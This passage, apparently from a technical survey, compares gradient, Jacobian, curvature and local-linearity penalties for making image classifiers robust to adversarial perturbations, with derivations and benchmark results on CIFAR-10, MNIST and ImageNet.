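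| Training | Clean | ℓ2, 80/255 | ℓ2, 320/255 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Weaker Jacobian penalty | 85.4% | 59.0% | 3.3% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
| Stronger Jacobian penalty | 78.9% | 61.4% | 8.4% | 42.2% | 11.2% |
| PGD-7, ℓ2 at 80/255 | 90.3% | 75.1% | 20.4% | 59.4% | 25.4% |
| PGD-7, ℓ2 at 320/255 | 76.0% | 67.6% | 58.3% | 59.1% | 38.4% |

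The penalty makes a network more robust to small perturbations. But the network trained with PGD at the smaller budget beats both penalised networks in every column, so it achieves greater robustness without lower clean accuracy. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the network with the stronger penalty has 11.2% accuracy, compared with 38.4% for the better adversarially trained network. Adversarial training used ℓ2 attacks, so the ℓ∞ columns don't favour it.

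The networks used ReLU, which made a strong gradient penalty much less effective in the 2024 ImageNet experiments, so smooth activations might narrow the gap. A wider search over penalty weights might also help a little. Stronger attacks could only lower these figures. PGD with 40 steps is a reasonable test, but it lacks the other attacks in AutoAttack, and averaging over restarts is more lenient than counting an image as a failure when any restart succeeds.

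The gap was smaller on MNIST. Under an ℓ∞ attack at 0.2, accuracy was 60.6% with the Jacobian penalty and 73.0% or 76.4% with adversarial training, depending on the perturbation budget used in training. At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, all of these networks had accuracies between 5% and 11%, too low to be useful.

The same experiments suggest that robustness depends on more than the size of the Jacobian. Noack and colleagues tried another penalty that acts only on the row for the correct class. It keeps this row small and pulls its direction towards a map of the important pixels, taken from an adversarially trained network. This method kept 18.8% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 11.2% for the stronger Jacobian penalty, even though the Jacobian penalty produced smaller norms and clean accuracy was about the same. The method can't replace adversarial training, because it needs an adversarially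 trained network to supply the maps.

### A Jacobian penalty for faster generalisation

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, use the squared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian in GrokAlign, a regulariser meant to speed up grokking. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. They estimate the norm with one random vector in logit space and found no advantage in using two or four.

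Their explanation of why the penalty helps also applies to adversarial examples. Ignoring constant terms, a ReLU network's scores at x are Jx, so the part of each row of J at right angles to x contributes nothing to the scores for that image. Ordinary training on x therefore doesn't penalise that part. An attacker can still exploit it, because a perturbation needn't point along x.

In the two-pixel network, the row (3, −5) of class A is the sum of (−1, −1), which is parallel to the image (0.5, 0.5), and (4, −4), which is perpendicular to it. The FGSM step (−0.1, 0.1) lowers A's score by 0.8, entirely through the perpendicular part, which a Jacobian penalty shrinks directly.

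Walker and colleagues prove a general version, which assumes that the network can change its loss on each training example independently and that the combined size of its Jacobian and constant terms at each example has a fixed limit. Under these assumptions, the training loss is lowest only if every row of the Jacobian at each training example x is a multiple of x. They also prove that such a classifier is as robust as possible among linear models whose constant terms are not too large compared with their slopes. This second result treats the network as linear around x, so it doesn't cover attacks that move the input outside the linear region containing x.

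The experiments measure the number of epochs until a network generalises, averaged over ten random initialisations. On 1,024 MNIST digits, the average fell from 2,070 epochs to 329 with the cross-entropy loss. It fell from 2,000 to 101 on finding the parity of three bits in a 40-bit string, and from 265 to 166 on addition modulo 61. These are large improvements, but these experiments don't measure robust accuracy. The paper's comparison under PGD concerns a kernel method for tabular data that doesn't use GrokAlign. In a further MNIST test, which added a Jacobian penalty to PGD training, a very large penalty weight drove the Jacobian to zero and ruined the classifier.

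### A penalty on what the ReLUs contribute

The method in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (August 2026) also acts on the whole network, but it doesn't penalise a norm of the Jacobian. For each ReLU layer, it subtracts the ReLU's input from its output, which gives zero for units that are on, and passes the difference through the remaining layers with their ReLUs removed. The result is a vector φ of class scores that describes how that layer's ReLUs affect the output.

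The training loss then adds γφ to the network's actual scores, where γ is a random number between −1 and 1. It computes the cross-entropy of the resulting scores against the class that the network already predicts. The penalty is small if adding γφ does not change the prediction.

There is good evidence that the method finds relevant directions. The same construction, run backwards towards the pixels, gives seven directions in the 784-dimensional space of an MNIST image. Removing these directions from AutoAttack's perturbations of an undefended network reduced the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.4%.

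They also tested the trained networks with AutoAttack, a stronger test than any used on the Jacobian penalties above. With perturbations of up to 7.5% of the image's ℓ2 norm, accuracy was 94.9% with the new penalty, 96.2% with three-step PGD training, 96.6% with 40-step training and 88.4% without a defence. At 15%, the accuracies were 60.3%, 72.5%, 76.0% and 17.5%, in the same order.

The new penalty performs about as well as adversarial training at small budgets, but this is weak evidence that it can replace adversarial training, because an undefended network does almost as well. At a budget of 1.2% of the image's norm, accuracy is 99.20% with the new penalty, 99.16% with 40-step adversarial training and 99.10% without a defence. The gap between the new penalty and no defence is only ten of the 10,000 test images.

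## Penalising the curvature of the loss

A gradient penalty makes the loss flat at the training images, but the loss can still curve upwards a short distance away. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, observed that adversarial training removes much of this curvature. They designed a penalty, CURE, that reduces it directly.

### Adversarial training straightens the loss

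The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, then fine-tuned them on DeepFool adversarial examples for 20 and 10 epochs respectively. They estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 test images before and after fine-tuning. In the original networks, a few eigenvalues were very large and the rest were small. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the large ones.

A more nearly linear loss also makes simple attacks nearly as effective as complex ones. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network was 38.0% accurate under FGSM but only 0.2% accurate under 20-step PGD. The fine-tuned network was 61.0% accurate under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

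Adversarial training doesn't always reduce the curvature of the loss. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that networks trained on single-step attacks had sharp bends in the loss close to the data points. These bends caused single-step attacks to miss adversarial examples that still existed nearby.

For a given slope at the image, a loss that bends upwards reaches the error threshold at a smaller perturbation than a straight one. This is compatible with the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. Their argument was about slope, which is a separate problem from curvature, and a linear loss with a shallow slope is safe.

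### How curvature shortens the distance to an error

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made this precise for two classes and a loss that is exactly quadratic around the image. Let c be the gap between the loss at x and the threshold for an error, g the input gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian (assumed positive), and u the corresponding unit eigenvector. The length r of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that causes an error then satisfies

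(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 ) ≤ r ≤ (|g·u|/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1 )

The lower bound assumes that the attacker can maximise both terms at once. A perturbation of length r raises the loss by at most ‖g‖r through the slope and ½νr² through the curvature, so it can't cause an error until ‖g‖r + ½νr² reaches c. The upper bound is the length of a specific successful perturbation along u.

With a gradient norm of 1 and a loss gap of 1, the lower bound is 1 at zero curvature, 0.73 at curvature 1 and 0.36 at curvature 10. Shrinking the gradient alone isn't enough, because high curvature limits how much this raises the bound. Halving the gradient norm doubles the bound from 1 to 2 at zero curvature, but raises it only from 0.36 to 0.40 at curvature 10, where even a gradient of zero would give 0.45.

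The two bounds coincide when the gradient points along u, as it does in the two-pixel network from the first section. There the first-order estimate of the distance is 0.181 and the quadratic estimate is 0.127, while the true distance is 0.123. The quadratic model is much more accurate, but its "lower bound" slightly exceeds the true distance because the real loss is not quadratic. A proven bound requires a limit on the curvature over a whole region.

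In real networks the gradient also lines up fairly well with u. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average cosine between them was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.02.

### From the Hessian to a difference of two gradients

CURE starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which penalises upward and downward bends alike. This sum is the squared Frobenius norm of H, and it equals an average over random vectors z with independent standard normal entries:

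Σλᵢ² = ‖H‖_F² = E‖Hz‖²

The program never needs H itself, because a difference of two input gradients approximates the product Hz:

Hz ≈ ( ∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x) ) / h

Random directions would be wasteful here, since only a few eigenvalues are large. A random unit vector picks up on average 1/3,072 of the sum of squares. A unit vector at a cosine of 0.43 to u picks up at least 0.43², or 18%, of the largest squared eigenvalue, and at a cosine of 0.90 it picks up at least 81%. CURE therefore uses one direction per image, the sign of the gradient scaled to length one:

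z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖₂

The researchers chose the sign of the gradient because they were defending against ℓ∞ attacks, but the gradient itself gave almost identical results. In the two-pixel network, the squared eigenvalues add up to 225, and ‖Hz‖² along the sign direction is 202.5.

The training objective, with the factor 1/h² absorbed into the weight γ, is

ℓ(x) + γ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂²

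CURE compares two gradients, whereas Finlay and Oberman take a finite difference of two losses. CURE's penalty is therefore zero for a loss with a constant slope, however steep.

The step h has to be large enough to cross into regions where different ReLU units are active. Within each region, the class scores are linear in the input, so their second derivatives are zero. The loss still has some curvature from the softmax, but this disappears when the network is confident. When the step crosses into other regions, the change in the gradient measures how much the loss curves over that distance.

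For CIFAR-10, h increased from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then stayed at 1.5. Since z has length one, each pixel value changes by 1.5/√3072, or 0.027. The paper gives the pixel range as 0 to 255, which would make this change only 0.027 of a level. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would be about 7 levels, close to the attack's budget of 8. The 0 to 1 scale fits the argument for a large step much better.

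### CURE's original results

The researchers fine-tuned ordinary networks with CURE for 20 epochs and attacked them with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | CURE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 79.4% | 81.2% |
| WideResNet, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 45.8% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 87.3% | 83.1% |

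CURE provides a lot of robustness without training on adversarial examples, but the abstract is generous in calling it "on par with adversarial training". CURE trails adversarial training by 7.4 points on ResNet-18 and 4.4 on WideResNet. The adversarial training figures come from Mądry and colleagues' paper, so other differences in training could account for part of either gap.

The SVHN comparison has the same weakness, since the 33% robust accuracy given for adversarial training is quoted from another paper. Under the same attack, ten-step PGD at 12/255, a ResNet-18 trained with CURE was 28.4% accurate. Clean accuracy was 91.1% with CURE and 93% with adversarial training. The researchers suggest that CURE falls short because adversarial training also controls higher-order terms, or because they had not found the best γ and h. They also ran checks for gradient masking.

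CURE's speed advantage is less clear than the paper's count of backward passes suggests. The count is two for the penalty and about ten for a strong attack, but training must also differentiate the input gradients with respect to the weights. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) later reported about 500 seconds per epoch for both CURE and three-step adversarial training, and about 100 seconds for ordinary training. Much of CURE's saving must therefore come from needing only 20 epochs of fine-tuning.

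### Penalising slope and curvature together

CURE leaves out the first-order term of the Taylor expansion. Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, derived a penalty from both terms, by placing the gradient and Hessian in one larger matrix:

M = [ H, g ; gᵀ, 1 ]

If δ′ is the perturbation δ with an extra entry of 1, the second-order estimate of the loss is ℓ(x) + ½δ′ᵀMδ′ − ½. Finding the worst δ within an ℓ∞ budget is NP-hard even for this estimate, so the derivation replaces the budget with the smallest ℓ2 ball that contains it, of radius √d·ε for d pixel values. This leads to the upper bound

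ℓ(x) + ½(dε² + 1) · E‖Mz‖₂ − ½

where z is again a random normal vector. One sample of z and a finite difference of gradients are enough in practice.

The formula can fall below the bound it is meant to give, because its proof sets E‖Mz‖ equal to the Frobenius norm of M, when the average can be up to 20% smaller. Replacing the ℓ∞ budget with an ℓ2 ball, on the other hand, loosens the bound. When Ma and colleagues attacked a trained network with PGD, the loss reached 7.0 within the ℓ∞ budget and 20.15 within the ℓ2 ball.

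A bigger difficulty is that the Hessian, like the gradient, vanishes when the network is confident. For logistic regression, the Hessian is P(1 − P)wwᵀ, where P is the predicted probability, and it shrinks to zero as P approaches 1. Training with the penalty evaluated at clean images produced networks with an average confidence of 99.99%, which made the penalty useless. SOAR therefore evaluates the penalty at a single-step adversarial example, using half the budget for the step and half for the penalty, so it is partly a form of adversarial training.

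They compared SOAR with ten-step PGD training and with a version of SOAR that penalises only the gradient, using a small residual network for CIFAR-10. All figures are for a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Targeted PGD on score differences | Square Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-10 | 80.6% | 42.9% | 39.0% | 47.8% |
| First-order penalty only | 65.8% | 32.3% | 27.6% | 35.9% |
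| SOAR | 88.0% | 56.1% | 18.3% | 35.9% |

Under ordinary PGD, SOAR appears to beat adversarial training by 13 points. Under the targeted attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, it trails adversarial training by 21 points and does worse than the first-order penalty. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which nearly vanishes when a network is almost certain, and SOAR's networks had an average confidence of 97.7%. The targeted attack follows differences between class scores, which don't flatten out this way. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy under the targeted attack was 52.6% for SOAR, 46.9% for the first-order penalty and 60.1% for adversarial training, so the curvature term may help at smaller budgets.

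Ma and colleagues also could not reproduce CURE's published results, either with the public code or with their own.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, use the quadratic estimate to choose a perturbation v, and then penalise the actual rise in the loss, ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x). Their method, SCORPIO, starts with a step of length ε along the gradient. It then computes g + Hv, the gradient of the quadratic estimate at v, and for an ℓ∞ budget moves v towards ε · sign(g + Hv). If v maximises the quadratic estimate exactly, the loss at x + v is below the true adversarial loss by at most Kε³/3, where K bounds the third derivatives. (The published theorem adds terms in the gradient and the Hessian, but neither is necessary.)

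SCORPIO is closer to adversarial training than its derivation suggests. It approximates Hv by (∇ℓ(x + hv) − g)/h. With h = 1, g + Hv becomes ∇ℓ(x + v), so the search for v is an ordinary multi-step attack. If the penalty's weight is also 1, the training objective is ℓ(x + v), as in adversarial training. The researchers tuned both h and the weight between 0.5 and 1.5.

This helps explain SCORPIO's good results. A CIFAR-10 network fine-tuned using SCORPIO with one search step was 66.0% accurate under 100-step PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 62.8% for three-step adversarial training. Versions with more search steps outperformed CURE and a gradient penalty, and came close to ten-step adversarial training.

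Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, compute exact Hessian-vector products instead of using a finite difference. They do this for the difference between the correct class's score and each other score, and take ten gradient steps to find the direction of highest curvature. Adding this curvature term to a gradient penalty improved robustness on MNIST at large budgets and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. But the ten-step search for every wrong class removes the main reason for avoiding adversarial training, and they didn't test the method on larger images.

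### Low curvature without a small gradient

Experiments with CURE can't separate the effects of slope and curvature, because multiplying the loss by a constant changes both. Srinivas and colleagues therefore measure normalised curvature, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian divided by the gradient norm. In the two-pixel network, this ratio is 15/√5, or about 6.7.

They also reduce curvature without differentiating with respect to the input at all. They prove that a network's normalised curvature can't exceed a sum over its layers, in which each term depends on how sharply that layer bends and how much the layers up to it can amplify a change. Training can therefore penalise the layers themselves. Their activation function is a shifted version of softplus:

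s(z) = (1/β) · ln( (1 + e^(βz)) / 2 )

The activation function approaches ReLU when β is large and the straight line z/2 when β is small. Each layer learns its own β, and the training loss includes a penalty on the sum of the βs. The method also fixes the amplification of the linear layers at one and penalises that of the batch-normalisation layers.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and attacked them with ℓ2 PGD. The accuracies under attack are for a budget of 0.2.

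| Training | Average gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Clean | Under attack | Seconds per epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 16.1% | 100 |
| Low-curvature layers | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 17.7% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 38.1% | 270 |
| Low-curvature layers and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 42.7% | 350 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 39.0% | 500 |
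| PGD-3 at 0.1 | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 45.0% | 500 |

Cutting the curvature to about a quarter of its original value without changing the size of the gradient adds less than two points of robust accuracy. Lowering the curvature adds nearly five points once a gradient penalty has made the gradient small. This fits the quadratic bounds, in which a large gradient lets a small perturbation cause an error even if the loss is linear.

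In the table, CURE reduced the gradient norm exactly as much as the gradient penalty did, left more normalised curvature, and gave almost the same robust accuracy. Much of its benefit may therefore come from a smaller gradient, although its formula doesn't penalise the gradient directly. CURE probably shrinks the gradient because, where the scores are linear, the Hessian of the loss is Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, so training can reduce the Hessian by shrinking the Jacobian J. Srinivas and colleagues use a similar decomposition to explain why the gradient penalty lowers curvature.

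These results are for small budgets. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows ℓ2 distances up to almost nine times the largest tested here. Curvature should matter more at larger distances, but a larger budget would also be harder for every method in the table.

### Low-curvature activations under adversarial training

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, kept adversarial training and changed only the activation function. Among smooth functions, those with lower curvature produced smaller top eigenvalues of the input Hessian and less overfitting. At the end of ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 33 points higher on training images than on test images with ReLU, but only 7 points higher with SiLU.

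Most of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the training images. Final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images was 49.3% with ReLU and 48.9% with SiLU. On CIFAR-100, final robust accuracy was higher with SiLU (24.3% against 18.8%), but stopping early gave about 26% with either function. In later experiments by Yu and colleagues, robustness peaked with activations much sharper than SiLU, which also suggests that less curved activations are not always better. They attribute the peak to the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, which was lowest in the same range.

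### Other uses of curvature since 2024

More recent papers apply the same ideas to other problems, such as dataset distillation. *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (2024) penalises curvature along CURE's gradient direction when compressing a training set into a few synthetic images, so that networks trained on those images have a less curved loss on real ones.

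Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, try to avoid using a curvature penalty, which they say takes about four times the computation of ordinary training. They prove, under fairly strong assumptions about the end of training, that a higher learning rate leads to a smaller top eigenvalue of the input Hessian. In their experiments, higher learning rates made gradient-based explanations of a prediction harder to manipulate. They did not measure whether the predictions themselves became more robust.

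Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, use curvature to choose the step size in single-step adversarial training. Here the danger is a downward bend, where the loss rises and then falls again, so that a full step overshoots the worst point. Let p be the sign of the gradient g, and let g′ be the gradient after a step of size α along p. If the loss is quadratic, it peaks at a step size of

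α* = α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁)

For example, if the slope along p has halved after the step, the peak is at twice the step. If the slope has not fallen, the method uses its maximum step. Backpropagation for the weight update can supply g′ with almost no extra computation, so SORA averages the ratio over past batches and uses the average for the next one.

On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while two earlier single-step methods reached 1.9%. Removing the adaptive step size lowered SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. On CIFAR-10, the computed step size stayed at its maximum after the first few batches, so the curvature estimate made little difference.

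## Penalising departures from local linearity

CURE compares input gradients at two points along one direction, so the loss can still bend sharply in other directions. The local linearity regulariser (LLR) of Qin and colleagues instead searches the whole perturbation budget for the point where a linear prediction of the loss is least accurate, and penalises the error there. Later researchers used similar penalties to keep single-step adversarial training from collapsing.

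### From linearisation error to adversarial loss

Write e(δ) for the linearisation error of a perturbation δ:

e(δ) = |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

Qin and colleagues define the local linearity measure as the largest such error within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of e(δ)

This gives a limit on how much any allowed δ can change the loss. The proof adds and subtracts the first-order term, then applies the triangle inequality:

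|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| = |δ·∇ℓ(x) + (ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x))|
≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + e(δ) ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

This bound holds for any differentiable loss, whereas the bounds behind CURE assume a quadratic loss. In the two-pixel network with a budget of 0.1, the first-order term is at most 0.3 and γ is 0.157. Their sum, 0.457, is exactly the rise in the loss under attack, because the same δ maximises both terms.

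For a deep network, nobody can compute γ exactly. A gradient search finds a large linearisation error but may miss a larger one, so a small measured γ doesn't guarantee robustness.

### The LLR objective still needs a search

The training objective is

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·∇ℓ(x)|

where δ* is the perturbation with the largest linearisation error, and λ and μ are weights chosen by experiment. Even with both weights set to 1, the objective can be lower than the adversarial loss, because the perturbation that is worst for linearity need not be the one along which the loss is steepest.

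For each batch, training proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the loss and the input gradient at the clean images.
2. Start δ at a random point within the budget. (At δ = 0 the error and its derivative are both zero, so a search from the clean image would not move.)
3. Take several gradient steps that increase e(δ), projecting back into the budget after each one.
4. Hold δ fixed and update the weights on the full objective.

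Each search step takes about as much computation as a PGD step, since it needs the input gradient at x + δ. The weight update also needs double backpropagation, because the objective contains ∇ℓ(x). LLR therefore saves time only if it uses far fewer steps than adversarial training. Qin and colleagues used two steps on ImageNet at 4/255. On CIFAR-10 they used 10 or 15, more than the seven Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training.

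They had some reason to expect that fewer steps would be enough. Their CIFAR-10 networks trained with one or two PGD steps had a γ of around 10 and 0% robust accuracy. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and robust accuracy rose to about 46%, though going beyond four hardly helped. This suggested that much of the benefit of the extra attack steps came from making the loss nearly linear, and that training could aim for this directly.

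### Why γ alone can be enough

A linear loss can still be steep, so it is not obvious that penalising γ should protect a network. Qin and colleagues argue that, with the cross-entropy loss, a steep slope usually brings curvature with it. Suppose the class scores change linearly, by Δz = Jδ. The slope of the loss along δ is then the average of Δz over the classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities, minus the change for the correct class. The curvature along δ is the variance of Δz under the same probabilities. If the correct class has probability P, its own deviation from the average adds P(δ·∇ℓ)² to the variance. Low curvature therefore forces a small slope:

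|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √( (2/P) · (γ + |q(δ)|) )

Here q(δ) is the error of the quadratic estimate of the loss. The argument assumes this error is small, which requires the scores to be nearly linear across the whole budget. It also requires P to be reasonably large, so it is of little use for images the network already misclassifies.

A simpler argument avoids both assumptions and uses only the fact that cross-entropy is never negative. Take the full step against the gradient. The linear prediction there is ℓ(x) − ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, and the true loss is at most γ higher. Since the true loss is at least zero,

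ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ ≤ ℓ(x) + γ

Putting this into the bound on the change in loss shows that the adversarial loss is at most 2ℓ(x) + 2γ. For the two-pixel network, this limit is 0.89, compared with a true value of 0.745. A network with a low clean loss and a low γ therefore can't have a high adversarial loss, provided γ is the true maximum error and not just the largest error a search found.

Penalising γ alone worked fairly well in experiments, but adding the gradient term raised robust accuracy from 49.4% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.3% to 47.0% on ImageNet.

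### LLR against retrained baselines

Qin and colleagues retrained the competing methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network, a Wide-ResNet-28-8, and the same smooth activation function, softplus. These methods included TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions for clean and attacked images. Their strongest attack targeted every wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random restarts, and an image counted as misclassified if any attempt succeeded. A weaker, untargeted attack raised the score of whichever wrong class was currently highest. All attacks used a budget of 8/255.

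| Training | Clean | Untargeted attack | Strongest attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLR | 86.8% | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 47.3% | 45.4% |

Adversarial training has higher accuracy than LLR under the untargeted attack but lower accuracy under the strongest attack. LLR's accuracy drops by only two points between the two attacks, as expected with a nearly linear loss.

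LLR's lead over TRADES is small. On a larger network, a Wide-ResNet-40-8, LLR reached 52.8% accuracy and the retrained TRADES 50.5%, but the published TRADES model, which has a different architecture, reached 52.6% under the same attack. Retraining also changed the baselines more than LLR improved on them. CURE's published network had 37.6% accuracy under the strongest attack, eight points lower than the retrained one. Qin and colleagues attribute such gains mainly to their learning-rate schedule.

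The ImageNet results are more impressive. They used a ResNet-152, the untargeted attack and the first 1,000 test images.

| Budget | Training | Search or attack steps | Clean | Robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | LLR | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| 16/255 | LLR | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial training | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |

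At 4/255, LLR trained in 7 hours on 128 TPU cores, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training. The 7.3-point gap in robust accuracy is too large to be chance, even with 1,000 images. The evaluation did not include the attack on every wrong class, which would have taken days with 1,000 classes.

At 16/255, LLR was no more robust than adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower. Qin and colleagues suspect that the budget is too large, because their attack erased objects from an image and added parts of others. The training schedule may also be a cause. The budget reportedly grew from zero to 16/255 over 90 epochs, but training stopped after 55. If both numbers are right and the increase was steady, the network never trained on perturbations larger than about 10/255.

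LLR's gain from using few steps is also in some doubt. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues reached 44.5% robust accuracy with two search steps and the γ term alone, whereas their adversarial training with two PGD steps reached 0%. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, got 48.4% from two-step adversarial training on a smaller network, with a better step size and learning-rate schedule. They evaluated against a somewhat weaker attack, though probably not weak enough to explain a four-point difference. With a single search step, LLR reached just 1.6%.

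### Catastrophic overfitting

These one-step and two-step baselines failed through catastrophic overfitting, a term from Wong and colleagues. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. For more than 20 epochs, the average loss under PGD stayed no more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, because the network had learned to resist the training attack without becoming robust.

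The loss had stopped being locally linear. Before the collapse, the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point had an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Within an epoch it dropped to 0.05, so the two gradients were almost perpendicular. A full FGSM step can then overshoot the worst point. Teymourian and colleagues found this in a collapsed network, whose accuracy under FGSM was low at 2/255 but high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting.

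Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the effect even in a shallow network, with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, so even a small random change to the input switched many ReLU units on. Setting this filter to zero raised the cosine similarity from 0.08 to 0.71.

They also explained why a random start had seemed to solve the problem. With the recommended settings, the random start and clipping shorten the average perturbation to about the length of a plain FGSM step of 7/255, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. When training was stopped before any collapse, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 gave 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with a random start. Random starts raised the longest workable step from 6/255 to 9/255, but the problem returned at 10/255, where robust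 accuracy was 0%.

However, a loss of linearity may not fully explain catastrophic overfitting. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) finds that, in a simple network, high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent it but isn't necessary.

### GradAlign keeps the gradients pointing the same way

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds this penalty to FGSM training:

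1 − cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) )

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. It needs no search, but it does need double backpropagation, which makes training about three times as slow as FGSM alone. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts.

| Training | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
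| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| PGD-2 | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| PGD-10 | 50.0% | 33.2% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets, and even at 32/255. But at 8/255, training with two PGD steps gave slightly better results and should take at most three times as long as FGSM. The case for GradAlign is therefore strongest at large budgets, where two-step training is also unstable. On ImageNet, FGSM training didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, and GradAlign didn't help.

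Other penalties can stabilise FGSM too. At 8/255, adding a squared gradient penalty gave 46.7% robust accuracy and adding CURE gave 47.3%, both close to GradAlign. At 16/255, CURE reached 25.4%, while the gradient penalty averaged 13.6% and varied widely between runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion say GradAlign does better because it depends only on the direction of the gradients, not their length.

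### ELLE avoids double backpropagation

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, measure linearity without any input gradients. Their method, ELLE, draws two random points x_a and x_b within the budget around an image, and a third point between them, x_c = (1 − α)x_a + αx_b, with α random between 0 and 1. If the loss is linear, its value at x_c lies on the straight line between its values at the other two points. The penalty is the squared departure from this line:

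[ ℓ(x_c) − (1 − α)ℓ(x_a) − αℓ(x_b) ]²

For a smooth loss, the quantity in brackets is approximately −½α(1 − α) times the curvature term vᵀHv, with v = x_a − x_b. ELLE therefore penalises curvature along random directions using only loss values. Training needs forward passes on three extra points per image, which takes more memory, but it requires only ordinary backpropagation. Training a CIFAR-10 network took 5.1 minutes with FGSM alone, 6.3 with ELLE and 15.9 with GradAlign.

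A variant, ELLE-A, switches the penalty on only when it seems necessary. The penalty's weight starts at zero, jumps to its maximum whenever the linearisation error is more than two standard deviations above its average so far, and decays otherwise. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, including results for N-FGSM, a single-step method that uses stronger random noise instead of a penalty.

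| Training | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ELLE | 42.8% | 18.3% |
| ELLE-A | 44.3% | 18.0% |
| GradAlign | 44.7% | 17.5% |
| N-FGSM | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| N-FGSM with ELLE-A | 45.1% | 20.5% |
| PGD-10 | 47.0% | 24.8% |

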